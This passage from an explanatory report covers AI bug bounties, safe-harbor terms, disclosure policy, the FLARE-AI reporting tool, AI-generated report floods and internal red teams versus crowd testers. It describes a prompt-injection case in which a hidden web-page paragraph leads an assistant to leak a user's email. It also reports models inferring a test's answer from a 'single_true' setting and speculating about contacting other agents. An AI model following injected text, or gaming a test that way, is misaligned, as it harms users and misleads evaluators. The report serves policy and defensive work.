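The last clause limits the promise to the organisation's own systems. If Marta's developer built its assistant on another company's model, it can authorise her to attack the assistant but can't bind the model's supplier, whose terms may prohibit jailbreaks. GitHub partly addresses this problem in its software bounty by passing the substance of a report to an affected third party only after that party promises not to take legal action against the tester. An AI developer could similarly ask its model supplier for permission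 before inviting anyone to test.

| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI promise | Anthropic's 2025 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover jailbreaks? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who judges good faith? | Not the company alone | Both sides, according to HackerOne's guide | Anthropic alone |
| Does it protect the tester's account? | Yes, with appeals and reinstatement | Only through a limited exemption from the terms | No promise |
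| Will the company help if someone else sues? | Yes, by confirming good faith | Yes, on request | No promise |

HackerOne switches on the software promise for every new program, but customers have to opt in to the AI one. HackerOne didn't name any customers that had done so in its announcement, but a tester can check for the badge on a program's page. Adopting the promise doesn't change a program's scope, so a company can agree not to sue Marta over a jailbreak and still refuse to pay for it.

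The guide also says that a company may not withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne argues that companies have a reason to offer this protection, because under some privacy laws a statement of authorisation may help distinguish a tester's access from a data breach that the company has to report. If so, customers may never learn that a tester saw their data.

### Bugcrowd's terms, and how common such promises are

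Bugcrowd's program briefs use legal wording by default from disclose.io, an open project that Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis helped start. The wording includes protections under the anti-hacking and copyright laws. Bugcrowd also works with customers to remove terms that would interfere with good-faith security research.

According to Bugcrowd's *Disclose.io and Safe Harbor*, a program gets "full" safe harbor status if the customer clearly sets out the scope, rewards, communication channels and disclosure policy. Otherwise the status is "partial", a weaker commitment. Testers can check a program's status before starting.

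The disclose.io wording covers security research, so even full status may not protect Marta's jailbreak unless the brief adds broader terms, as OpenAI's did. HackerOne's AI promise is clearer about this kind of testing, but Bugcrowd's default applies even to customers who would never think to choose an AI option. Ellis himself has called for a safe harbor tailored to AI.

Most vendors promise testers no legal protection. Piao and colleagues found safe harbor clauses in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of the others. Together, that works out to about 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five. Companies that mention AI tend to have more complete policies, so the gap doesn't show that they wrote these clauses with AI in mind. The count also includes promises that cover only software intrusion.

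Policies are often just as vague about which laws testers must obey. Among policies that don't mention AI, only 9% name specific laws, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Others tell testers to follow "all applicable laws", which is little help to someone in Dhaka testing a product from California.

### Who decides whether a tester may publish?

Under Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms*, every report is the customer's confidential information unless the program brief says otherwise. In a private program, testers can't mention that the program exists. Testers also assign the rights in their findings to Bugcrowd, and they can lose their rewards for breaking the rules.

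Confidentiality also covers duplicates and reports that reviewers reject as out of scope. This is a particular problem for AI flaws, because many programs exclude them. If Marta submits her jailbreak to a program that doesn't accept jailbreaks, she earns nothing and still can't publish it. Bugcrowd advises testers who want to keep the right to publish an out-of-scope flaw to report it directly to the company instead, which Marta needs to know before she submits.

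Bugcrowd's guide gives customers three examples of a disclosure policy:

- Coordinated disclosure allows publication after the company has fixed the flaw and given permission.
- Discretionary disclosure requires the company's explicit permission.
- Non-disclosure rules out publication altogether.

None of these gives the tester a date after which she may publish without permission, and neither does Anthropic's policy. Anthropic asks testers to wait for written notice before telling the public or a third party, although it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

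Developers have a better case for delaying publication of AI flaws than of most software bugs, because they often can't fully block a jailbreak. Publishing the prompt could spread a method that still works, perhaps on other companies' models too.

But without a time limit, a company can keep a flaw secret by never finishing the repair. In the meantime, customers trust a product that the company knows is unsafe, other developers don't know to check theirs, and a criminal may find the same method independently. A deadline gives the company a reason to act. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues include an agreed deadline, usually 90 days, in their model rules for researchers.

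A sensible compromise would be to publish the warning and the method on different dates. After 90 days, Marta could announce that the assistant can leak a user's email when it reads a web page, and report how often her attack worked and what the developer has done about it. Users could then decide whether to disconnect their inboxes. She could withhold the hidden paragraph until the developer has blocked the route. Her warning would give attackers a hint, but they would still have to work out most of the attack themselves.

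### When several developers share a flaw

If Marta's page also hijacks assistants from three other companies, the developer that receives her report probably won't tell those companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness.

Bugcrowd's confidentiality rules would probably stop a tester who finds a flaw in one company's product from telling other companies about it. She could test each of their assistants separately and report those results, but she would need each company's permission. Anthropic handles this better than most companies. It asks testers to report separately to every affected company and promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws elsewhere.

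Even testers who are free to tell everyone about a flaw face a lot of paperwork. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. As a result, some testers tell only one company. Shayne Longpre, who led much of this research, told WIRED in an article carried by MIT Media Lab that others keep quiet because they fear the consequences.

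In March 2025, 34 researchers, including staff of Bugcrowd and HackerOne, proposed a shared system for reporting AI flaws. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the plan. Testers would fill in a standard report giving the AI system, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it violates and, for bad outputs, how often they appear. Developers would offer safe harbor and extend their bounties beyond security. Bugcrowd and HackerOne stand to gain, because the researchers recommend reporting interfaces like theirs over a plain email address.

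A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, such as model developers, hosting services and app makers, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would decide how long to delay publication and help handle requests for more time. A company that had missed its deadline would have to justify an extension to an outside body.

### FLARE-AI

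Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. It is an attempt to build the part of this system that routes reports, and is based on a survey of 12 reporting systems by Longpre and colleagues. The survey involved 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Bugcrowd and HackerOne.

Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously: Anthropic's form on HackerOne, the AI Incident Database, and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps organisations deal with shared software flaws. Anonymity helps testers who fear losing their accounts, though anyone who wants a reward will eventually have to identify themselves. Nine systems allowed public disclosure, and eight shared reports with other organisations.

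The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Testers wanted short forms, but recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Longer forms didn't necessarily collect the right information. Developers need to know which version of a model failed and whether the tester reached it through a website, an app or another company's product, but most forms collected only the model's name. Only CERT and Google asked whether the tester had already published the flaw or was about to.

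FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If a tester answers yes to the last question, the normal process stops and the form directs them to the proper authorities, so that they don't submit illegal evidence. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Testers must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30.

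FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems the tester named. Marta could list all four assistants, choose their developers and an incident database, and send the report to all of them at once. She could also download the report and deliver it herself. FLARE-AI doesn't require her to identify herself. It also doesn't keep a central copy of the report, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws.

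At its release, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the developers changed the form in response to their comments. The developers haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and acknowledge that small companies may struggle to connect their systems to it.

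FLARE-AI doesn't change the rules of a bounty either. Bugcrowd considers a report for a reward only if the tester submits it through Bugcrowd's site, and its terms then make the report confidential. Marta would have to file there separately, and she could lose the reward if she also sent her findings to the other three developers and a public database. A tester who needs the money therefore has good reason to tell only one company. Customers could remove this conflict by stating in their briefs that testers may share a flaw with other affected developers.

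## What do AI-written reports and AI testers do to the crowd model?

Platforms now receive more valid reports than before, but a smaller share of all reports is valid. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, told Help Net Security that submissions have grown 2.8 times since January 2025, while valid reports have grown 1.9 times. The valid share has therefore fallen by about a third.

Suppose a platform used to receive 100 reports a week, 30 of them valid. It would now receive 280, with 57 valid, so the valid share would fall from 30% to about 20%. The starting figure of 30 is invented, but the share would fall by about a third whatever the figure was. Customers would learn of 27 more real flaws a week, and reviewers would have to deal with 223 invalid reports instead of 70.

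Sprague says most of the other reports are duplicates, out of scope, merely informative or spam. A growing share is still waiting for more information from the tester or a decision from the customer, so the valid share may recover a little as reviewers catch up.

HackerOne can't say how much of the growth is due to AI, because it often can't tell whether a person, a model or both wrote a report. The timing suggests that AI contributes a good deal. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's account of the problem, Lee dates a surge of more than 100% to the release of more advanced AI models and tools in February 2026.

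Standoff 365's own platform in Russia shows a similar pattern. According to Kommersant's *Баги от ума*, the platform received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, 126% more than in all of 2025. It accepted 4,700 of them, compared with 3,200 in the same months of 2025. Those figures imply that the accepted share fell from at least 39% to about 26%. But accepted flaws rated critical or high rose by 68%, faster than accepted reports overall, so the extra reports weren't all trivial.

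### Cheap to write, slow to disprove

Someone who has never used Marta's assistant could ask a chatbot for a report on it and within a minute have a plausible web page, an invented server log and a claim that the hijack works 60% of the time. The reviewer then has to spend half an hour building the page, filling a test inbox and running the attack ten times. Ten failures would be enough to reject the claim, because a hijack that works 60% of the time would fail all ten times in only about one in 10,000 such tests.

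At half an hour each, the 70 reports that weren't valid used to take 35 hours a week, and the 223 would take about 112. For each valid report, the time spent on reports that weren't valid would rise from 70 minutes to nearly two hours.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, fared worse than average. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that more than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but fewer than 5% were in 2025, when the project received twice as many reports as the year before. If 2024 was a typical year, then for every 100 reports with at least 15 real flaws that year, curl received 200 reports with fewer than 10 in 2025. Stenberg also says that each report now takes longer to judge, and that some reporters paste his follow-up questions into a chatbot and send back the answer.

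Elastic, a software company, receives 600 to 850 reports a year through HackerOne. It says its analysts spend most of their time on reports they eventually close as informative or not applicable, a problem that existed before AI and that AI has made worse.

An accurate report can also add nothing if someone else has already reported the same flaw. Linus Torvalds, who created the core of the Linux operating system, complains of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). Lee likewise attributes high duplicate rates at programs that cover open-source code to many testers running the same scanners over the same files. Public programs in general have suffered more than private ones.

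The backlog of reports also hurts good testers. Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, told Help Net Security that companies now take far longer to review real reports, and that he can't see himself continuing to send original research to some programs he has helped for a decade. If others do the same, the share of valid reports could fall even if the amount of spam doesn't grow.

### Limits, tiers and freezes

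Platforms and customers have responded mainly by restricting who may report and how often. HackerOne limits how many reports an unproven tester can submit. This works better alongside its identity check, because a limit of four reports does little to stop someone who can open a new account every day.

GitHub uses that limit in the public part of its program, where newcomers get up to four submissions while they establish a record. It also requires a working demonstration of the flaw and closes reports of anything on its published list of ineligible findings, which can hurt the tester's standing. A rule like this is well suited to automatic closing because it requires little judgment. Closing suspected duplicates automatically is riskier. Software comparing Marta's web page with last week's calendar attack might classify them as the same flaw, even if the developer's repair stops only one.

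In July 2026 GitHub split its rewards between the public program and its invitation-only tier, as GitHub set out on its blog:

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

A critical flaw previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more in the public program, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Testers qualify for the VIP tier by reporting one critical flaw, two high-severity flaws, four medium or seven low. GitHub says testers "don't earn more by submitting more", but someone who reports seven low-severity flaws for a total of $1,750 can then earn about four times as much for the next one. The split gives newcomers an achievable way to reach the higher tier. But a newcomer who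 finds a critical flaw gets a third of what a VIP tester would, and GitHub loses out if the newcomer sells it elsewhere.

Limits on reports can block people who have found real flaws. Apple capped the number of reports a tester may have open and made those who reach the cap wait 30 days. Sims reports in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that the cap initially stopped Bynario, a seven-person security team, from reporting five flaws, including one that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Testers can ask for a higher quota, and Apple has since contacted the team. A cap that rises automatically with each accepted report would avoid most of this trouble.

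HackerOne reviews reports from proven testers first. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, acknowledges that this makes others wait longer, and argues that it is fair only if newcomers can raise their standing quickly and all testers can see and repair theirs. Those conditions are reasonable, but a newcomer can't raise their standing while their first good report sits unread for two months.

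Google went furthest in responding to automated reports. In October it froze submissions of product flaws to its open-source bounty because most of the automated reports were invalid. Reports filed before 1 October still count, and some flaws that affect Google Cloud may qualify under another program, according to Help Net Security. The freeze doesn't cover Google's AI bounty, so Marta could still report a hijack of its assistant.

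Other programs have stopped paying while continuing to accept reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which funded rewards for open-source flaws, paused, and Node.js stopped paying as a result, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. HackerOne attributed the pause to a changed balance between findings and the capacity to fix them, which is a different complaint from Google's. A volunteer project can be overwhelmed by valid reports if nobody has time to write the fixes, and filtering out spam doesn't solve that problem.

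### Have the responses worked?

Little of the published evidence is good enough to show how AI-written reports and AI testers affect the crowd model. Stenberg says leaving HackerOne had "an immense impact" on the number of reports curl received, but the project ended its rewards and changed its reporting channel at the same time, so either change could explain the effect. Curl returned to HackerOne a month later.

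Lee says HackerOne's changes have produced "meaningful improvements" but gives no numbers. The company has built AI agents that look for duplicates and flag urgent reports, and a system that sends each report to a suitable analyst. HackerOne's *Beyond the Noise* quotes one customer, the mortgage lender Veterans United, as saying it cut validation from 20 minutes per report to five. If every customer managed that, 280 reports would take about 23 hours to check, less than the 33 hours that 100 reports used to take. But the figure comes from one satisfied customer on a sales page, and it doesn't include the time needed to fix the flaws.

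A fair test would compare similar programs that did and didn't adopt a limit. It would count valid reports as well as rejected ones, because a limit that halves spam could also halve the number of critical flaws reported.

### The case for variety

Sprague argues that AI makes the crowd more valuable. Models are good at finding familiar kinds of bugs, she says, but adding more models doesn't add much variety, especially when they have learned from similar data and examine the same targets. A thousand people bring different skills and ideas about how to attack a system. Her best example is a refund process that a customer can abuse. The code may work as written, and only someone who knows why a refund is supposed to need approval can see the flaw.

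A crowd is more likely to find a flaw when its testers work in different ways. Suppose each of 100 testers has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. If they divide into 20 groups of five and everyone in a group uses the same tool in the same way, there are only 20 independent attempts, and the chance falls to 64%. If all 100 do exactly the same thing, the chance is only 5%, the same as for one tester.

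That argument supports using a varied crowd, but the crowd may be getting less varied. Bugcrowd (2026) says 82% of the testers it surveyed use AI, up from 64% in 2023. The duplicate reports Torvalds described would be expected if many testers used the same models with similar prompts. Testers who know something about a business or a language can still ask a model different questions, but people who paste in a web address and wait for a report add almost nothing.

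Sprague also points out that HackerOne's testers earned more than $47 million in bounties in the first half of 2026, over 25% more than a year before. This shows that customers still pay for findings, but some of the money presumably went to people whose AI tools did most of the searching. She says that the growth isn't evenly shared and that easy findings pay less. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 72% of testers named flaws in business logic, such as the refund example, as their fastest-growing category. Sprague rightly calls that evidence "suggestive rather than conclusive". Testers could be moving to these flaws because AI has taken the easier work. Sprague also has a financial interest in the crowd model, since she runs a company that sells access to the crowd.

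### The case for a few experts

The opposing view is that a few experts with good AI tools can do most of what the crowd used to do. Bynario, a team of seven, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. The same seven people say they used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks in 2026.

Fully automatic testers have also done well in ordinary bounties. HackerOne counted more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents in its 2025 figures, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’* (2025). One such tester, built by the company XBOW, reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard with 285 reported vulnerabilities, as NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* recounts. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the work, credits its success to checking each finding with conventional software instead of relying on a language model's output, a check that many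 of the people flooding curl skipped.

OpenAI now arranges much of its own testing this way. In November 2026 it announced a partnership with the security firm Cathedral Systems, whose researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses and test fixes. The researchers will join an internal security sprint, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*. For the previous sprint, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its product engineers to finding and fixing flaws, and used its coding tool Codex to reproduce vulnerabilities and draft patches.

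A second partner is Hacktron, which got into OpenAI's internal code in July. Zhang, in *Partnering with OpenAI*, says Hacktron will focus on OpenAI's connections with other companies' services and get broader access to OpenAI's most advanced models.

OpenAI says its own security agent, Codex Security, also found many problems during early internal use, including a critical login flaw affecting the separation between customers, and that the company patched them within hours. It has since turned the approach into a product, Daybreak Red Team. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026), the product reads an application's source code, tries out possible attacks and can check bug bounty reports. Customers could therefore use it for some of the triage they now pay a platform to do.

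Unequal access to the best tools widens the gap between the experts and everyone else. In August 2026 OpenAI named 16 companies that may use its specialised cyber models on clients' systems, while the clients receive only the findings (listed in Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings*, 2026). A part-time tester in Dhaka is competing against people with more time and a better model. There are good reasons to restrict a tool that can break into companies, but if the crowd then finds fewer vulnerabilities, the cause may be its weaker tools rather than a lack of skill.

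OpenAI raised its bounty rewards in the same announcement as the partnerships, as TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports, and it first noticed Hacktron through the bounty. The partnerships therefore don't show that OpenAI has given up on the crowd. It had also hired an outside firm, SpecterOps, to attack its systems continuously as early as March 2025, according to eWeek. The open bounty could plausibly become mainly a way to discover people like Hacktron, who would then move to private work on better terms.

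OpenAI could find out how much the crowd still adds by comparing lists. Suppose the experts find 40 flaws in a product, the crowd finds 30, and 10 appear on both lists. If the two groups searched independently, a standard estimate of the total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

The experts and the crowd have together found 60 different flaws, so an estimated 60 remain. The crowd found 20 that the experts missed, which is worth paying for. If 28 of the crowd's 30 were already on the experts' list, the estimate would be only 43 flaws in total, with 42 found, and the company might reasonably cut back its bounty. But if both groups use the same model, they will find and miss the same flaws, so the estimate will be too low and the product will look almost clean. Sprague's warning about correlation applies just as much to a crowd as to a few experts.

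### Software flaws and behaviour flaws

Most of this evidence concerns software flaws in Macs, websites, open-source code and the systems around OpenAI's models. Automation may not have advanced as far in finding flaws in a model's behaviour, though automated tools have already helped find universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

Automation works best when software can check whether it has succeeded. A tool attacking a web server can check that it has read a forbidden file. Marta's hijack is nearly as easy to check, because her server either receives the email or doesn't. She could have a model write 500 versions of the hidden paragraph overnight and test each one ten times. Automated testing of hijacks should therefore improve quickly, and as it does, reviewers will probably receive large numbers of near-identical variants.

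Jailbreaks are harder to check because someone has to decide whether the model's answer is dangerous. Some testers in Anthropic's first trial satisfied the grading checklist without getting useful answers, and an automated tester would do the same more persistently.

Bias falls somewhere between the two. A program can submit thousands of pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, far more than a person would have the patience for. But the difficult part is thinking of a group and a situation in which it might suffer, and somebody has to do that before the automatic test starts. A nurse might do it by noticing that a chatbot dismisses pain in one kind of patient.

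HackerOne's valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 222% while the number of programs covering AI doubled, so if both figures cover the same two years, reports per program rose by about 60%. The figures don't show how many of these reports concern a model's behaviour or how many came from automated tools, so it's unclear which kind is growing. OpenAI, at least, still considers it worthwhile to pay people for jailbreaks, since in July 2026 it doubled its main reward for finding one.

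### The platforms' other businesses

The platforms are also selling AI that can do testers' work. In May 2026, Bugcrowd launched training environments built with technology from Mayhem Security, a company it had acquired. These environments are collections of vulnerable software in which a model receives a score for each attempt to find, exploit or repair a flaw, and improves through repetition. Bugcrowd says it offers hundreds of thousands of them and that leading AI developers, which it doesn't name, already use them.

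Bugcrowd therefore earns money from testers' findings and from helping to build models that may replace some of those testers. These interests conflict even if Bugcrowd never misuses a report. If better models bring more spam, its customers need more triage, which Bugcrowd also sells. It also has a stake in the answer when a customer asks whether to spend next year's budget on people or on AI.

HackerOne's conflict is more direct because its penetration-testing service uses AI agents that look for flaws in customers' systems. If one of those agents finds a flaw shortly before Marta does, her report is a duplicate and she earns nothing, and HackerOne itself records which came first. It could reassure testers by giving its agents' findings time stamps that an outsider can check, and by publishing how often those findings turn testers' reports into duplicates.

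Platforms have also become more dependent on the AI companies whose products their testers attack. HackerOne's assistant for reviewing reports runs on Anthropic's Claude, according to Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude*, and Anthropic pays HackerOne to run its bounties. HackerOne also works with OpenAI on Patch the Planet, a scheme to repair open-source software, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026).

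None of this shows that HackerOne treats either company's flaws more gently. But Sprague herself argues that the checker should be a different model, method or mind from the one that did the work. By that standard, a report about Claude, written with Claude's help, needs a reviewer who isn't relying on Claude.

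## What do the platforms add to an internal red team, and what do they miss?

Platforms give a developer testers with different skills and ideas from its own staff, at a cost that compares reasonably well with salaries. But most of these testers see only the finished product. They miss failures that happen during training or with the safeguards switched off, and failures too rare for one person to notice.

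### What an internal red team can do

An internal red team is a group of employees who attack their own company's systems to find flaws. Suppose Priya is on the red team at the company that makes the assistant Marta tests. Weeks before release, Priya can test an unfinished version, switch off its filters, read its logs and ask the people who trained it why it behaves as it does. Marta can't test the assistant until customers have it.

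OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes what a developer can do with such access. OpenAI ran many of its tests without the filters that protect the public version, to check that the model behaves safely by itself. For biology, it also tested a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because testers can't tell how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses every question about them.

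Staff can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. On one set of difficult hacking problems, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, speculated about other agents and how to contact them in 43% of the attempts that OpenAI sampled. Astra did so in under 4%. An outside tester would have seen the models' actions but not this reasoning.

Reading these records can expose a faulty test. In one biology test, a model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing that only one would. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred this from a setting whose name included "single_true", and has since retired the test.

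Developers now automate much of this work. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to write jailbreaks and prompt injections that test new models and train them to resist. It also retries jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI chose these tests and graded its own model, so the results deserve some caution. It has already corrected Astra's scores on one set of health tests because of a misconfiguration.

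A company can also recruit testers from its wider workforce. Cha, Lugo and Tan describe in *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products* how Salesforce, a business software company, offered employees a cash prize for the best report on its AI coding tool. Some entrants examined whether the tool would use gender when it wrote code to predict what customers buy. Salesforce says it then cut problematic responses to hostile prompts by 90% through further testing and added safeguards.

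| | Internal red team | Platform crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased models, versions without safeguards, reasoning text and logs | Usually the public product, sometimes a private test version |
| Timing | From training onwards | Mostly after release |
| Range of people | Limited by whom the company hires | Wide, though a few testers file many of the reports |
| Independence | The developer controls their pay and careers | Not employees, but the developer sets the scope, access and rewards |
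| Cost | Salaries, whatever they find | Rewards for valid findings, plus fees and staff time for review |
| Coverage | Can work through a checklist and record what passed | Whatever testers choose to examine |
| Getting a fix made | Can go directly to engineers and training staff | Can report a flaw but not repair it |

The table describes a large AI developer. A start-up with eight employees may have no red team, in which case crowdsourced testing is better than none, provided someone has time to read the reports.

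### Does a varied crowd find more?

Longpre and colleagues argue that outsiders bring a wider range of subject knowledge, new ways of finding flaws, independence and speed. They also point out that developers can't find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in ways its developer never considered.

The argument for variety depends on diminishing returns. Suppose an assistant has 20 technical flaws, such as leaks between accounts, and 20 language flaws, such as threats in Bengali that its safeguards miss. A technical tester has a 30% chance of finding each technical flaw and a 1% chance of finding each language flaw. For a language tester, the chances are the other way round. If everyone works independently, the average results are:

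| Team | Technical flaws found | Language flaws found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten technical testers | 19.4 | 1.9 | 21.3 |
| Five technical and five language testers | 16.8 | 16.8 | 33.6 |

In an example with invented numbers, the first five technical testers find most of the technical flaws, so the next five add fewer than three. Replacing those next five with language testers adds almost 15 language flaws. The mixed team finds fewer technical flaws, so a company that cares only about those would do better with ten technical testers. The pattern holds whenever testers with the same skills keep finding the same flaws.

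Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested a version of this idea. They drew on a theory by Brady and colleagues that each tester has a particular mix of skills and habits, which exposes some bugs and soon runs out of new ones. Using data from 35 public HackerOne programs, they found that each tester discovered a limited number of bugs in any one program. The total rose slightly faster than the number of testers:

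bugs found ∝ (number of testers)^1.10

At that rate, a program with twice as many testers finds about 2.1 times as many bugs. The extra testers may not account for the whole increase, because a large, famous company attracts more testers and probably has more bugs for them to find.

Browser security reports allow a more direct comparison between outsiders and staff. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined years of these reports for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. Outsiders filed 12,221 of the 25,358 valid reports on Chromium and 1,837 of the 6,066 on Firefox.

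In both browsers, staff and outsiders reported significantly different mixes of flaws. On Chromium, staff most often reported errors in which a program reads or writes beyond the memory it has reserved, while outsiders most often reported errors in which it uses memory it has already released. The flaws reported by the two groups also differed in severity and in the parts of the browser affected.

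This is good evidence that bounty hunters don't simply repeat what staff do, but staff might still have found the same flaws a month later. With thousands of reports, even a fairly small difference can also be statistically significant. Outsiders can read the source code of both browsers, whereas testers of a commercial AI model usually can't inspect the model or its training data, so crowdsourced testing may add less for AI models than it does for browsers.

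Tests of Astra provide some evidence from AI too. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections planted in outside material. Gray Swan, the company that runs the agent contests, tested Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. If attempts were independent and each had the 0.21% success rate from OpenAI's tests, that attacker would succeed only about 3% of the time.

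The two tests used different scenarios, and Gray Swan selected its attacks, so this gap doesn't show exactly how much the crowd added. But it suggests that testing a model with the developer's own automated attacker can make the model look safer than it is.

A crowd is most valuable when it finds the flaws that attackers would otherwise find first. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited, too few for firm conclusions. In Firefox, relatively few of the outsiders' reports concerned the component that attackers exploited most often. A company that sees the same pattern in its AI product could pay more for flaws in the neglected component.

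### How many of the testers matter?

A platform with two million registered testers may depend on a few hundred of them. Walshe and Simpson found that the top 100 users of HackerOne filed 40,690 of almost 72,000 vulnerability reports, or about 57%. The top five filed nearly 10%.

Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) uses similar figures to argue against bounties. It discusses a Facebook-funded study of 61 HackerOne programs and Facebook's own program. A small number of testers were indispensable, and only 4–5% of the bugs reported to the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. Trail of Bits concludes that hiring security consultants is more practical, but as a security consultancy it would benefit if companies agreed.

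Marten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, replied that the study covered only a fragment of his company's data and wasn't representative, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*. But he accepted that a few testers do much of the work.

That concentration weakens the argument that a crowd brings variety. If five people file a tenth of all reports, the crowd's range of skills is narrower than its size suggests. The argument still partly holds, because a company can't know in advance who the best testers for a new product will be, and an open program is one way to find them, as OpenAI did with Hacktron.

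### How quickly do discoveries run out?

New programs usually get a burst of reports, then far fewer. Maillart and colleagues estimated that the rate of discovery falls in proportion to *t*^−0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. By that estimate, a program finds about a third as many bugs in week 16 as in week 1, and about a fifth as many in week 52.

Walshe and Simpson instead describe a fairly constant rate after the initial surge. The two findings are similar, because the rate in the formula falls steeply at first and then very slowly. The weekly rate drops by only another quarter between the end of the first year and the end of the second, which would look almost like a straight line on a chart of total bugs found.

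Testers leave a program partly because the next bug is harder to find and partly because a better opportunity comes along. In Maillart and colleagues' simplest model, each new program launched on HackerOne in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month for each existing program. Rewards rose as testers found more bugs in a program, but not fast enough to make up for the falling chance of finding another.

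Atefi and colleagues found a similar pattern in browsers. When two people found the same flaw, the second report often came within days of the first, and rediscovery became much less likely after that. The researchers infer that the number of easy flaws is limited, while other flaws may stay hidden for a long time. When a bounty program receives few reports, testers may therefore have found the easy flaws while harder ones remain.

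Katie Moussouris and researchers at MIT and Harvard found that adding people removes only so many bugs before automated tools become necessary, according to eWeek's *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say*. They also doubted that bounties would do much to stop well-funded attackers, such as national intelligence agencies, who know their targets in depth.

Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing attention to major updates and recruiting new testers instead of working harder to keep successful ones. The recruiting advice conflicts with OpenAI's loyalty bonus, which rewards returning testers. But a model update may change the assistant's behaviour enough to give experienced testers new flaws to find, so this advice may apply less strongly to AI than to a website that barely changes.

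### How independent is the crowd?

An outside researcher on a disclosure platform can call an AI assistant unsafe without worrying about her next promotion. A member of the internal red team might hesitate to tell her manager to delay a launch that the whole company has worked on for a year. She might also miss a problem because she shares her colleagues' assumptions about how people will use the product.

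But the developer decides which failures Marta may report, what she can test, how much she earns and, in most programs, whether she may publish. Piao and colleagues found that many vendors exclude whole kinds of AI flaw. Testers can't independently check a problem that the developer has ruled out of scope. Those who depend on private invitations also have a reason to avoid arguments with developers.

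Some testers hope to be hired. By 2013, Google and Mozilla had each hired at least three successful bounty hunters, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. Hiring them makes sense for the company, but Maillart and colleagues warn against designing a bounty mainly to recruit, as they say Uber did in 2016. People who don't expect a job offer may stop taking part, and those who do may work to impress the employer.

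A company can also make outside testers less independent by guiding them too closely. Salesforce hired a vendor to attack its coding tool, and advises other companies to give vendors examples of good and bad prompts and to review their work along the way. This should produce more relevant tests, but it also encourages the vendor to look for problems the company already has in mind. Some of the budget should therefore pay for testing without examples.

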